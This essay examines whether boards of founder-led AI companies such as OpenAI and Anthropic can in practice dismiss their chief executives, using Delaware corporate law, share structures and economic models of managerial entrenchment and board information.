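# Formal Board Authority and De Facto CEO Power in Founder-Led AI Companies

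## Who can dismiss the head of an AI company

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, the company's chief executive and one of its founders. Within five days the board had agreed to reinstate him, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

When a board dismisses a chief executive, the dismissal usually stands. The OpenAI case is the best-known exception, and it matters beyond one company because OpenAI had designed its board to put a public mission ahead of investors' returns. OpenAI's (2023) announcement of the dismissal still described the nonprofit that this board ran as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". A board that cannot enforce a dismissal will struggle to impose anything else the chief executive resists, including a limit on what the company builds.

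### Directors, officers and shareholders

A business corporation divides power among three groups. Shareholders elect the directors, normally once a year. The directors, acting as a board, approve the largest decisions and appoint the officers. The officers, led by the chief executive, run the company from day to day. The founder of a technology company often belongs to all three groups.

Each company adapts this arrangement in two documents, its charter and its bylaws. The charter, called the certificate of incorporation in Delaware, is the founding document that the company files with the state. The bylaws are internal rules on matters such as meetings and terms of office, and they cannot contradict the charter or the law.

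Delaware's rules matter most here because OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, are both Delaware corporations. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV*, puts a company's business and affairs under the direction of its board unless the charter provides otherwise. It leaves the choice of officers and their terms to the bylaws or the board. It does not specify who may remove an officer, and a majority shareholder once tried to use that gap.

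Vice Chancellor Noble (2015), in *Gorman v. Salamone*, held invalid a bylaw that let shareholders remove officers directly. John Gorman, who could vote most of the stock of Westech Capital, a Texas financial services company, had adopted the bylaw by written consent in July 2014, then used it to oust the chief executive and take the job himself. Noble reasoned that shareholders may write bylaws about how a board makes decisions, but that choosing who runs the company is a substantive business decision for the directors. He quoted an earlier opinion that "a board's most important task is to hire, monitor, and fire the CEO." Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Invalidates Written Consent* (2018) summarises a ruling in which the same court rejected a similar attempt at TradingScreen. Holders of most of the common stock had signed a consent replacing the chief executive, although the bylaws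 gave that decision to the board.

The charter ranks above the bylaws and can give shareholders a power over officers that a bylaw cannot. *Gorman v. Salamone*, a note on the case by the law firm Hodgson Russ, points out that express charter language can reserve the removal of officers to shareholders. Few companies have had reason to write such a clause, but SpaceX, discussed below, did.

Without a clause of that kind, an owner who wants a new chief executive has to replace the directors and then have the new directors dismiss the officer. Under the Delaware Code, the holders of a majority of the votes can generally remove one director or the whole board, with or without cause. If the directors' terms expire in different years (a staggered board), shareholders can remove them only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. If the charter entitles one class of shares to elect certain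 directors, only that class can remove those directors without cause. At Anthropic, a Long-Term Benefit Trust of financially disinterested trustees holds the class of shares that elects and removes most of the board, according to the company's prospectus for investors, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Directors cannot remove one another. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* cites a 2010 case, *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, as the latest statement of that rule. A chief executive who also sits on the board can therefore remain a director after being dismissed as chief executive, unless the bylaws make the board seat conditional on the job, as Westech's did.

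Procedure also matters, because a few hours can decide a contest over control. A board decides by a majority of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum. It can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing, and a chief executive on the board is unlikely to consent to his own dismissal. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter VII*, gives shareholders more freedom. Unless the charter forbids it, they can act without a meeting or prior notice once the holders of enough votes have signed a written consent. So a founder who controls the votes and hears of a planned dismissal may be able to replace the directors before they meet.

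Directors also owe fiduciary duties, the obligations the law places on people who manage what belongs to others. An article on the OpenAI affair in LegalTech News describes the two main ones. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves of the material facts before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests before their own. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I*, a charter may free directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Where a charter does so, directors who dismiss a chief executive honestly run little risk of paying damages, even if they handle the dismissal badly, so fear of the courts is a poor explanation for a board backing down.

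### Company forms and share arrangements

The rules so far are for companies whose shareholders have votes in proportion to their shares. AI developers have departed from that model in several ways.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Delaware law gives it "members" instead, and where its documents do not define them, the Delaware Code treats whoever is entitled to elect the board as the members. If the directors choose their own successors, they are therefore also the members, and by default a majority of them can remove a fellow director, which directors of an ordinary company cannot do. In 2023, OpenAI had a nonprofit parent and a profit-making subsidiary, and investors put their money into the subsidiary. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, explained that investors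 in a more traditional company could have voted the directors out, but OpenAI's investors could not. Legally, the board's position was about as strong as a board's can be. OpenAI has since reorganised. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the commercial company and appoints and removes all of its directors.

That commercial company is a public benefit corporation, and so is Anthropic. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV*, defines this as a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. The ordinary rules on appointing and dismissing officers still apply, but directors can safely act on a wider range of reasons. Law360's *Del. Ruling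 Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) describes a Delaware Court of Chancery decision that directors of such a company need not pursue the highest price for shareholders when they sell it, as directors of an ordinary corporation sometimes must. By the same logic, a board could dismiss a highly profitable chief executive for endangering the public purpose. Forcing a board to do so would be difficult, because only shareholders can sue over the balance, not the public whom the company is meant to benefit. To sue, shareholders need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, a stake worth $2 million if that is less.

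Supervoting shares can give a founder control of the board. Delaware's default is one vote per share, but a charter can give some shares more. Suppose a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one. If the founder owns a fraction *f* of all the shares, they cast 10*f* votes out of a total of 1 + 9*f*. That is a majority when *f* exceeds one eleventh, so a founder who owns just over 9% of the shares can elect the whole board.

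SpaceX, the rocket company that now also owns the AI developer xAI, took this further in the charter it presented to investors in May 2026. Its Class B shares, which insiders hold, carry ten votes each. Elon Musk, the founder and chief executive, holds 85% of the votes according to Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026), or 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity according to Fortune (2026). In most companies with two classes of shares, the board keeps the formal right to dismiss the founder, even if the founder could then replace the directors. At SpaceX, only a vote of the Class B holders can remove Musk from his posts, and Musk controls that vote, according to Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists it as a Texas corporation, so the Delaware rules above do not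 govern it. Founders usually defend such arrangements as protection for long-term plans against impatient investors. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), whose members include large pension funds, has opposed them since 1985. In a letter to SpaceX, CII (2026) argued that votes should be proportional to holdings because that keeps the board accountable to all shareholders.

A tender offer can also affect a dismissal, although it gives nobody a vote. Employees of a private company often hold shares, or units that entitle them to part of its profits, but have no public market in which to sell them. In a tender offer, as the term is used here, the company arranges for investors to buy some of those holdings at a set price. For many employees, this is the only chance to turn years of such pay into cash. OpenAI was preparing a tender offer at a valuation of $86 billion in November 2023,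 and the dismissal of its chief executive put the sale in doubt. An employee in that position has a financial reason to want the chief executive back, whatever they think of him.

### Formal authority, de facto power and entrenchment

Everything described so far except the tender offer concerns formal authority, the legal right to decide under statute, charter, bylaws or contract. De facto power is the ability to determine what happens in practice, whoever holds that right. Lawyers writing in LegalTech News drew this distinction from the OpenAI affair, arguing that the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but that his following among the staff, the investors' support for him and his network in Silicon Valley "gave him the real power". They made this judgement after the event, and it doesn't establish which of those sources of support were decisive.

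The worry that managers escape their owners' control is much older than the technology industry. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that ownership of large American companies had become separate from control. Shares were spread over many thousands of people, so no owner had enough at stake to organise against the managers, who in effect chose the directors meant to supervise them. Berle and Means classed 44% of the 200 largest non-financial corporations as under management control.

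In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling turned this observation into a theory. They treated the manager as an agent who acts for the owners, or principals, but has different interests. A manager who owns the whole company bears the full cost of any money spent on personal comfort or pet projects, but one who has sold 90% of it bears only ten cents of each dollar. Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as the sum of what owners spend on monitoring managers, what managers spend on binding themselves by contract, and the loss that always remains despite both.

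Dismissal is the bluntest remedy for such costs, so managers have a strong motive to prevent it. A manager who succeeds is protected from dismissal even when a replacement would serve the board or the owners better, which economists call managerial entrenchment. It is hard to establish that a replacement would be better, since an entrenched chief executive can look identical from outside to one the board keeps because nobody else could do the job as well. Entrenchment can have a legal basis, as at SpaceX, or it can result from circumstances that leave the board's legal right to dismiss intact but make it ruinous to use.

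### Why AI developers are a hard case

In Berle and Means's account, managers were safe from dismissal because shareholders were scattered and passive. Investors in AI developers are few, rich and attentive, which should make a chief executive easier to remove, but other features of the business tend to make it harder.

The first constraint on a board that wants to dismiss its chief executive is the company's need for money. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates that the company had raised $141 billion in all by October and still had $131 billion of it, against commitments to buy computing power of roughly $800 billion. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*,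 report $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases. Either figure far exceeds the company's cash. Even so, cash gives a board time, because a company that can wait two years to raise more is in a stronger position than one that must close a round next month.

Computing power comes from a handful of suppliers, some of which are also investors. Microsoft was both a supplier to OpenAI and an investor in it in 2023, and Confino judged its ability to withhold computing resources a bigger threat than any refusal of future funding. Experienced researchers are also scarce, and rivals are ready to hire them. If they leave together, the company loses much of its expertise. Finally, when a company's products do not yet exist, investors tend to bet on its founders. Anthropic acknowledges something similar by listing the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks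 to investors, as *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports.

Under these conditions, a company can depend on its chief executive in three ways. The first is fundraising, since a successor might not be able to raise the new capital that the current chief executive can. The second is key staff, the employees who could do similar work elsewhere and whose joint departure would seriously damage the company. The third is the loyalty of existing investors and suppliers of computing power, who can create difficulties for a board they distrust.

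A company's dependence on its investors and employees protects the chief executive only if they support the person rather than the company. Investors who value a company for its models and customers will probably fund a successor. Employees may sign a letter of protest and then stay, particularly if no other employer can match their pay or equipment. These pressures can also reinforce one another. A threat by the staff to leave alarms investors, whose shares would lose most of their value, and an investor willing to finance a new venture gives the staff somewhere to go. When all of these groups back a dismissed chief executive at once, as they did at OpenAI, it is difficult to tell which one the board could have withstood alone.

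## How boards lose real control through information and the choice of directors

A board can lose control long before anyone threatens to resign or withdraw money. Directors tend to approve the chief executive's proposals when they know much less than the chief executive about the company's work, and those who owe their seats to the chief executive have little desire to look for reasons to refuse. In both cases the board keeps its formal authority, and its minutes look much like those of a board that makes its own decisions.

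### Who decides when only one side knows the facts

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) uses "real authority" to mean control over decisions that comes from knowing more than the person with the right to decide. De facto power is broader because it can also come from money or loyalty.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate, such as a board and its chief executive, must choose one project or none. At the start all the projects look alike, and at least one would do serious harm, so anyone who cannot tell them apart prefers doing nothing to picking at random. The board's favourite project is worth *B* to the board, and the chief executive's favourite is worth *b* to the chief executive, perhaps in prestige or career prospects. Because their interests partly overlap, each also gains from the other's favourite. The board gets α*B* on average from the chief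 executive's favourite, and the chief executive gets β*b* on average from the board's. Both α and β are above zero and at most one, and a high α means the board loses little by giving way.

Each side then investigates. The board learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the chief executive does so with probability *e*. If the board learns this, it picks its favourite project. If only the chief executive does, he recommends his favourite and the board approves it, because α*B* is better than nothing. If neither does, no project goes ahead.

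Suppose *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.8. The board makes the choice in 20% of cases. The chief executive makes it in (1 − 0.2) × 0.8, or 64%, of cases, and in the remaining 16% no project goes ahead. The board formally approves every project that goes ahead, but the chief executive chose about three quarters of them.

Investigation costs the board gₚ(*E*) and the chief executive gₐ(*e*), and both costs climb ever more steeply as certainty approaches. The expected payoffs are therefore:

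Board: uₚ = *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − gₚ(*E*)

Chief executive: uₐ = *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − gₐ(*e*)

Both sides raise their effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. Writing g′ for the cost of that last bit of effort, the two conditions are:

Board: (1 − α*e*)*B* = gₚ′(*E*)

Chief executive: (1 − *E*)*b* = gₐ′(*e*)

The board's condition shows why sensible directors may choose to know little, because investigating is worth only what it adds to the outcome they would get by trusting the chief executive. That gain shrinks as the chief executive becomes better informed or shares more of their aims. Under the chief executive's condition, the chief executive benefits fully from finding a good project only when the board has not learned enough to impose its own, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. As the board monitors more closely and *E* rises, the chief executive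 puts in less effort, which Aghion and Tirole describe as a loss of initiative.

If investigating costs the chief executive *be*²/2, for example, the condition becomes *e* = 1 − *E*, which fits the earlier figures of *e* = 0.8 and *E* = 0.2. If the board then raises *E* to 0.5, *e* falls to 0.5, the chief executive's share of decisions drops from 64% to 25%, and the cases in which nobody knows enough to act rise from 16% to 25%. With α at 0.9, the board's expected payoff before its own costs falls from 0.776*B* to 0.725*B*. With α at 0.5, it rises from 0.52*B* to 0.625*B*. Close monitoring is thus most worthwhile where the board and chief executive want different things. A board charged with a public mission may agree with its chief executive on most business matters and still have a low α on the few decisions that the mission exists to govern.

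This model does not include dismissal. The closest case is an extension in which the chief executive can start a project without approval and the board can stop it later, at a cost. The board then intervenes only when the stakes exceed that cost. Dismissing the chief executive is an extreme form of such a reversal, so by this reasoning directors may tolerate a long series of disagreements, none serious enough to justify a crisis, before they act.

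### How success buys a friendlier board

Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach asked how a board's members are chosen, whereas Aghion and Tirole take the superior as given. In *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998), they argued that directors and the chief executive negotiate, openly or tacitly, over who fills each vacancy. The chief executive's bargaining power depends on how able he appears compared with possible successors.

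In *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, Hermalin and Weisbach (2003) describe a board that first estimates the chief executive's ability from the company's early results and may then dismiss him. If it keeps him, the two sides bargain over his pay and the board's independence. The board then decides whether to make the effort to assess his ability more closely, which independent directors are more willing to do. If that assessment is unfavorable, the board dismisses him.

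A chief executive who has done well already expects to keep the job, so closer scrutiny by the board can only put it at risk. He can ask for more money, less independent directors, or both. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008) explain in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* why directors concede more on independence. Each extra dollar of salary costs the company a dollar, but a board that thinks its vigilance is about right loses almost nothing by reducing it slightly. The resulting, less independent board also thinks its vigilance is about right, so another small reduction seems to do little harm too.

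Some evidence links a chief executive's power to a less independent board. Among the studies that Adams and colleagues survey, Boone and co-authors found fewer independent directors where the chief executive had served longer or owned more shares, and more where the company had reputable venture capital backers. Baker and Gompers, however, found no significant link with length of service. Such comparisons between companies are also weak evidence, because companies that keep a chief executive for many years differ from others in many ways.

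*CEO-Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2019) avoided that problem by following the same companies over time. Its data cover more than 16,000 chief executives of listed American companies between 1918 and 2011. Board independence fell as a chief executive stayed on, and it fell faster after strong results, as the theory predicts. But the average fall was only 0.14 percentage points a year. At that rate, a chief executive would need about 70 years to turn one independent seat on a board of ten into a dependent one. The link between tenure and independence disappeared after 2002, when the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began to require independent majorities, although long-serving chief executives then became more likely to chair the board as well.

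Graham and colleagues may have missed part of the drift because they counted directors as independent if they had never been officers of the company and did not share the chief executive's surname. An old friend or a partner in another venture would pass. Even so, a board's initial independence was the strongest predictor of its later independence, up to 30 years on. In a founder-led company, the founder usually helps choose the first directors, so much of the founder's influence over the board may come from the company's start rather than from later success.

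Graham and colleagues also cast doubt on the idea that a strong chief executive's hold on the board reflects only ability. When a chief executive died in office, the company's share price did about 3% better if that person had been powerful, meaning a founder, a long-serving chief executive or one who also chaired the board. If investors had thought such people were irreplaceable, they would have sold their shares.

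Celentano (2020), in *How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value*, fitted a model of bargaining between boards and chief executives to data and found that most of the surplus went into the chief executive's pay. This fits poorly with a theory in which boards would rather give up independence than raise pay. Founders may differ from the average chief executive, since someone who already owns a large stake gains little from a higher salary and a great deal from staying in charge.

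Not all boards grow friendlier. *Biased Boards* (2024), a post on Columbia Law School's corporate law blog, mentions chief executives who see their directors as too aggressive and mainly concerned with their own reputations. The post cites the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive as an extreme example of this antagonism. Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining account does not predict a hostile board at a thriving company unless someone other than the chief executive shaped the board's membership or the directors were judging him by something other than the company's results.

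### Why a chief executive tells a vigilant board less

Directors advise and monitor the chief executive, and they need the same information for both. Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira model this overlap in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). A chief executive who tells the directors everything gets better advice but also makes it easier for them to interfere. The more independent the board, the more interference he expects, so he tells it less. Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendlier board that monitors him less strictly, because he will tell it more.

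Aghion and Tirole reach a similar conclusion with a model in which the subordinate, here the chief executive, decides whether to share early information that would make the board's own investigation easier. Sharing it raises the chance that the board imposes its preferred option, which is worth β*b* to him. It also lowers the chance that he gets his own preferred option, which is worth *b* but requires his own investigation to succeed, with probability *e*. He therefore shares the information only if β is greater than *e*, so the better informed he expects to be, the more closely the board's preferences must match his before he shares. If *e* is 0.8, he stays silent unless the board's preferred option would give him more than 80% of what his own would.

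OpenAI's board said it dismissed Altman for a lack of candour. These theories can explain why a chief executive would withhold information, which they treat as a reaction to the board's vigilance. They explain false statements less well, because a chief executive loses the trust that made directors defer to him if they catch him making one.

Adams and Ferreira's model does not include dismissal, which Ferreira and Li (2026) added in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*. In their model, a chief executive finds a possible deal and must judge it. The deal's difficulty and the chief executive's knowledge are each equally likely to take any value between zero and one, and nobody can observe either. The judgement is right if knowledge at least matches difficulty, which happens half the time. A chief executive who cannot solve the problem can ask the board for help. But those who need help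 have average knowledge of one third, against one half for chief executives in general, so the request makes the board more likely to look for a replacement. To keep such requests coming, the owners accept some entrenchment by choosing a board that will sometimes retain a chief executive even when a better one is available.

Ferreira and Li then give the chief executive an AI system that he can consult privately and at almost no cost. He needs the board's advice less often and tells it less. The owners respond by making the board friendlier still, which leads to fewer dismissals and lower pay. If directors use AI too, the effect weakens, but it reverses only if AI improves their skills considerably more than the chief executive's. The result is purely theoretical and concerns owners who want good deals. An organisation that set up its board to restrain the company would lose more from a friendly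 board, because a board that never refuses cannot restrain the company, however well informed it is.

The theories differ in what an observer should expect to see:

| Theory | Board composition | Candour | Timing of dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and Tirole | Taken as given | The chief executive shares early information only if the board's favourite project suits him well enough | Not in the model; costly reversals wait for high stakes |
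| Hermalin and Weisbach | Independence falls with success and length of service, and rises after poor results | Not in the model; the board pays for its own information | After poor results, and sooner where the board is independent |
| Adams and Ferreira | Owners may prefer a friendly board | Falls as the board becomes stricter | Not in the model; Ferreira and Li add dismissals after requests for help |

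None of these models predicts that a board that had been content to defer to a highly successful chief executive would dismiss him. Something outside the models has to change first, such as who sits on the board or what its members have learned from someone else.

### Nonprofit directors choose one another

Hermalin and Weisbach had ordinary companies in mind, where shareholders vote on the directors and profits measure the chief executive's performance. At a nonprofit whose directors elect their own successors, there are no shareholders to break a deadlock over a vacant seat. The chief executive's bargaining strength is also harder to judge, because a public mission has no equivalent of quarterly profit and directors can see a year of rapid growth as either a success or a danger.

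Vacancies can then matter more than performance. Suppose five members of a nine-person board support the chief executive and four would dismiss him. If three of his supporters leave for unrelated reasons and the remaining directors cannot agree on replacements, the four become a majority of the remaining six and can dismiss him, though he has done nothing differently. Departures among his critics would likewise protect him by accident. Evidence on how often this happens is scarce. Adams and colleagues left nonprofits out of their survey, noting that data on them are hard to obtain and research is less developed.

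A separate body can choose the directors instead, as the Long-Term Benefit Trust does for most of Anthropic's board. This takes the choice out of the bargaining between the chief executive and the sitting directors. It helps less with the problem of information, because trustees who learn about the company mainly from its chief executive depend on that person as much as an uninformed board would.

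### Part-time directors and technical work

Most outside directors have other jobs, and for them the cost gₚ(*E*) rises steeply. At an AI developer, they may have to judge whether a new model is safe to release, a question on which specialists disagree. Many directors do not see supervision as central to their role. In a mostly European survey cited by Adams and colleagues, 45% of respondents described overseeing top management as part of their job, while 75% named setting strategy and direction. Adams and colleagues also doubt that a board could detect serious misconduct without help from auditors, regulators or the press.

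Adding directors doesn't necessarily make a board better informed. Aghion and Tirole consider several superiors who share the benefit of a good decision equally and who all become informed if any one of them does. Each gains only a fraction of the benefit and hopes a colleague will do the work. Suppose a single overseer would learn the facts half the time, and the effort required rises with the square of the probability of learning them. Five such overseers would together learn the facts only about 32% of the time, if the subordinate's effort stayed the same. The result depends on how quickly the required effort rises. If each person can easily learn a little but hardly anyone can learn a lot, five overseers will find out more than one.

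Time pressure also gives the chief executive more control. In another version of the model, the board can start checking only when a proposal arrives, and the product will earn money only until a rival replaces it. Checking delays that income, so the board checks less when the product's life is shorter. Aghion and Tirole add that a chief executive with an unwelcome project might submit it late to escape scrutiny, although the delay could make directors suspicious. AI models go out of date quickly, so their developers' boards could plausibly face this problem.

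A board without expertise can still use its formal authority if the relevant information is "hard", Aghion and Tirole's term for information that the other side can verify. Directors who cannot tell a harmful project from a harmless one can refuse approval until the chief executive produces evidence that rules out the harmful one. Such evidence could be test results that an outside specialist can reproduce, but not a chief executive's assurance that a model is safe. This works only if directors know which question to ask and are willing to delay a launch until they get the answer.

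*How CEO-Friendly Should Boards With Limited Attention Be* (Gregor and Michaeli, 2021) studies the same decision from the directors' side. An empire-building chief executive reports on an investment, and the board chooses how much further to investigate before it votes. A chief executive who writes the report has some influence over whether the directors think it is worth investigating further.

### When an employee goes to the board directly

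In all these models, the board gets information only from its own inquiries and the chief executive. A chief scientist or head of safety who speaks to directors privately is a third source, and one who understands the technical work. This raises *E* with little effort from the directors. The chief executive also gains less by withholding facts that the board can hear from someone else. Private access of this kind is probably the easiest way to weaken a chief executive's control over information.

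Employees are also an unreliable source of warnings for the board. Their jobs usually depend on the chief executive, so they have reason to wait until matters seem grave or a departure is already likely. Directors may therefore hear nothing for years and then a great deal within weeks. If they then dismiss the chief executive, the decision looks sudden to outsiders and unconnected with the company's results.

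The director who hears the complaint also faces a risk. Adams and colleagues describe a model by Vincent Warther in which each director forms a private impression of the chief executive, and one who voices a bad impression may lose their seat if the others disagree. Several directors can share doubts while each believes the others are satisfied. An employee who speaks to more than one of them can quickly end that silence.

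Directors who act on such information have to persuade people who have not seen it. Hermalin and Weisbach predict that a company's share price will fall when the board dismisses a chief executive based on private information, and rise when the dismissal is based on public information. As of 2003, they knew of no test of this prediction. If the employee supplied hard information, such as messages or documents, the board can show it to staff and investors unless doing so would expose the source. If the employee supplied only an account of a colleague's conduct, the directors may be right but have no evidence to show them.

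## Why a chief executive can become too costly to dismiss

A board may be independent, know all it needs to about its chief executive, and still keep him when it would prefer someone else, because dismissing him would harm the company more than his faults do. Several theories explain how a company gets into that position, and a simple rule for the board's choice makes them easier to compare.

### A rule for dismissal

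Let *K* be the value to the board of keeping the chief executive. If it dismisses him and the key staff stay, the outcome is worth *S*. If it dismisses him and they leave, the outcome is worth *D*. The board thinks they will leave with probability *q*, so dismissal is worth, on average, (1 − *q*)*S* + *qD*. The board should dismiss him if this exceeds *K*, which gives the condition:

*q* < (*S* − *K*)/(*S* − *D*)

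The top of the fraction is the board's gain from a successor if all goes well, and the bottom is the damage if the staff leave. Suppose *K* is 60, *S* is 80 and *D* is 10. These numbers, like those in the other worked models below, are illustrative and not estimates for any company. The limit is 20/70, or about 29%. The directors should therefore keep the present chief executive if they think there is a 30% chance that the staff will leave with him, even though they believe a successor would be worth a third more to them if the staff stayed.

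The values are the board's, and a board with a public mission may rank the outcomes differently from investors. Directors may want to dismiss a chief executive because they think he is taking dangerous risks with AI. If the staff leave and rebuild the same work at another company, the danger remains and the directors no longer have any say over it. They may consider that worse than a ruined company, which makes *D* negative. Other directors may think that closing the company would serve the mission better than carrying on as before, which puts *D* above *K*, so the threat of departures would not deter them from dismissing him.

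| If the staff leave | *D* | Dismiss if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| The company is badly damaged | 10 | 2/7 (29%) |
| They rebuild the work beyond the board's reach | −20 | 1/5 (20%) |
| The company closes, which partly serves the mission | 50 | 2/3 (67%) |
| The company closes, which the board prefers to keeping the chief executive | 65 | No limit |

Closure serves such a mission only if the work stops. Let *r* be the chance that the departing staff rebuild the project elsewhere. If closure is worth 65 when the work ends and −20 when it is rebuilt, then *D* = 65 − 85*r*, which drops below *K* once *r* exceeds 1/17, or about 6%. When a rival is ready to hire the team, directors who would sincerely accept closure therefore face the same kind of pressure as any other board.

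### Investments that suit one manager

Shleifer and Vishny (1989) explained in *Management Entrenchment* that a manager can make himself harder to replace by investing shareholders' money in projects that he runs better than any likely successor would. In their example, a railway company has spare cash and a chief executive with a background in railways. He upgrades the line even if shareholders would do better with a dividend, because the company will then have a greater need for a railway expert.

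In their model, a manager of ability α who invests an amount *I* in such projects earns the company α*B*(*I*) − *pI*. *B*(*I*) is the profit per unit of ability, which grows more and more slowly as investment rises, and *p* is the cost of each unit invested. A successor would have lower ability, α′, in the same line of business. The company cannot recover money it has already spent, so the board compares only what each manager would earn the company from now on, a difference of (α − α′)*B*(*I*). This gap widens with every further investment, which lets the manager bargain for more pay.

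Shareholders would want him to stop investing where α*B*′(*I*) = *p*, the point at which another unit earns only what it costs. A manager who owns a fraction β of the shares continues until:

β[α*B*′(*I*) − *p*] + (1 − β)*f*′(α − α′)*B*′(*I*) = 0

The first term is what he loses as a shareholder by investing too much. The second is what he gains in pay, where *f*′ is the part of any increase in the gap that he can claim.

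Suppose the manager's ability is 10, the successor's is 9, *B*(*I*) is 2√*I*, and *p* is 1. The manager owns a tenth of the shares and can claim a third of any increase in the gap between him and the successor. The best investment for shareholders is 100, but he invests 169. The company's value before his pay falls from 100 to 91, while the gap grows from 20 to 26, so his pay rises by 2. This fits Shleifer and Vishny's warning that the pursuit of small gains can cause large waste. A founder with a bigger stake would have less reason to overinvest.

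The board in this model dismisses the manager only if a successor would earn the company at least a certain amount more, which Shleifer and Vishny call *C*. They interpret *C* as a measure of the board's leniency and lack of oversight. But the dismissal rule can also be written *S* − *K* > *q*(*S* − *D*), which suggests that *C* could also reflect the expected loss from staff leaving. With *S* at 80, *D* at 10 and an even chance that the staff leave, a successor has to be better by more than 35. Even a vigilant board would then keep the manager when a successor would be better by 20, and would look weak to outsiders.

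Researchers have difficulty showing that managers choose investments to make themselves harder to dismiss. Shleifer and Vishny concede that they could hardly rule out the simpler explanation that managers choose such projects because they enjoy them. The same doubt would apply to an AI developer whose chief executive commits the company to vast purchases of computing power. Those commitments make the company depend on the person best able to raise money, but another chief executive who believed in the technology might have signed them too.

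### People whom the company cannot own

Shleifer and Vishny argue that a manager can protect his job by having valued employees who would quit if he left. Hiring people does not generally protect him as well as building a specialised plant, in their view, because a successor can dismiss them. The manager can promise valued employees promotion or higher pay without putting it in a contract. These employees believe him because they trust him personally, or because they think he judges their work better than a stranger would, so they expect less from the company under anyone else. He has a reason to avoid written contracts, because they would also bind his successor. Shleifer and Vishny conclude that such a manager "will make sure that his departure is disruptive." They mention the film director Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, its chief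 executive, left.

This argument affects how to interpret the finding by Graham and colleagues that share prices did better when a powerful chief executive died in office. When a chief executive dies, the company probably keeps his relationships with staff and customers and no longer has to pay him for them. A chief executive whom the board dismisses can take those relationships to a rival. A board can therefore be right to keep a chief executive whose death would raise the share price, and studies of deaths may understate how much a dismissal would harm the company.

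Some protection from dismissal may also benefit the owners. *Executive Compensation and the Optimality of Managerial Entrenchment* presents a model in which a manager with some job security can trust a promise to be paid years later. The owners can then use deferred pay to keep the manager working hard.

No contract can force a person to work. *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Hart and Moore, 1994) bases a theory of borrowing on this fact. Human capital, meaning a person's skills and knowledge, is inalienable because nobody can seize it or sell it separately from the person. An entrepreneur who needs money cannot commit himself to stay with the project. Because he could always default or quit, there is an upper limit to what he can owe an investor at any date.

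Suppose a project will yield 100 with its founder, but an investor who took the assets could get only 40 without him. If the founder can hold out for everything above 40, an investor who is owed 70 must settle for 40. A sensible investor foresees this and keeps the debt to 40 or less. A board that dismisses a founder is like an investor who has taken the assets. It has the 40 and whatever a successor can add, but no claim on the other 60, which depended on the founder.

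The model is much simpler than a real company. Bolton, Wang and Yang (2014) note in *A Theory of Liquidity and Risk Management* that it has a single fixed project with cash flows known in advance, and that the value of the entrepreneur's human capital is certain. It also concerns one entrepreneur's skills, whereas a dismissed chief executive threatens an AI developer mostly through the skills of other people.

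*Power in a Theory of the Firm* (Rajan and Zingales, 1998) argues that power comes from controlling access to a critical resource, and that this can work better than owning it. The resource may be a machine, an idea, or one person's talent. Employees with access to it develop skills, many of which are worth less anywhere else. They then follow whoever controls the resource, because they would lose the value of those skills if they fell out with that person. At an AI developer, computing power could be such a resource. Researchers can do little without it, so a chief executive who decides which teams get it could build a following without owning any shares.

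Zingales (2000), in *In Search of New Foundations*, illustrates the danger for shareholders with the British advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. In 1994 its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, proposed a generous package of share options for himself after several years of poor returns. American fund managers who held 30% of the shares were furious, and shareholders voted the package down. Saatchi left, and several senior executives soon resigned and joined him and his brother in starting a rival agency, which quickly won some of the original company's most important clients. Much of the business consisted of people who were free to leave, so the fund managers' votes gave them less control than they had assumed.

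In a later article, *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, Rajan and Zingales (2001) traced the mistake to an earlier point, when the directors supervised appointments and pay but let management decide who reported to whom and who dealt with which clients. Those arrangements determined whom the staff and clients would follow. They also cite a finding that 71% of the companies on a list of fast-growing young American businesses had founders who exploited an opportunity created by their previous employer. They argue that easier access to finance has made it simpler for employees to leave and buy equivalent equipment.

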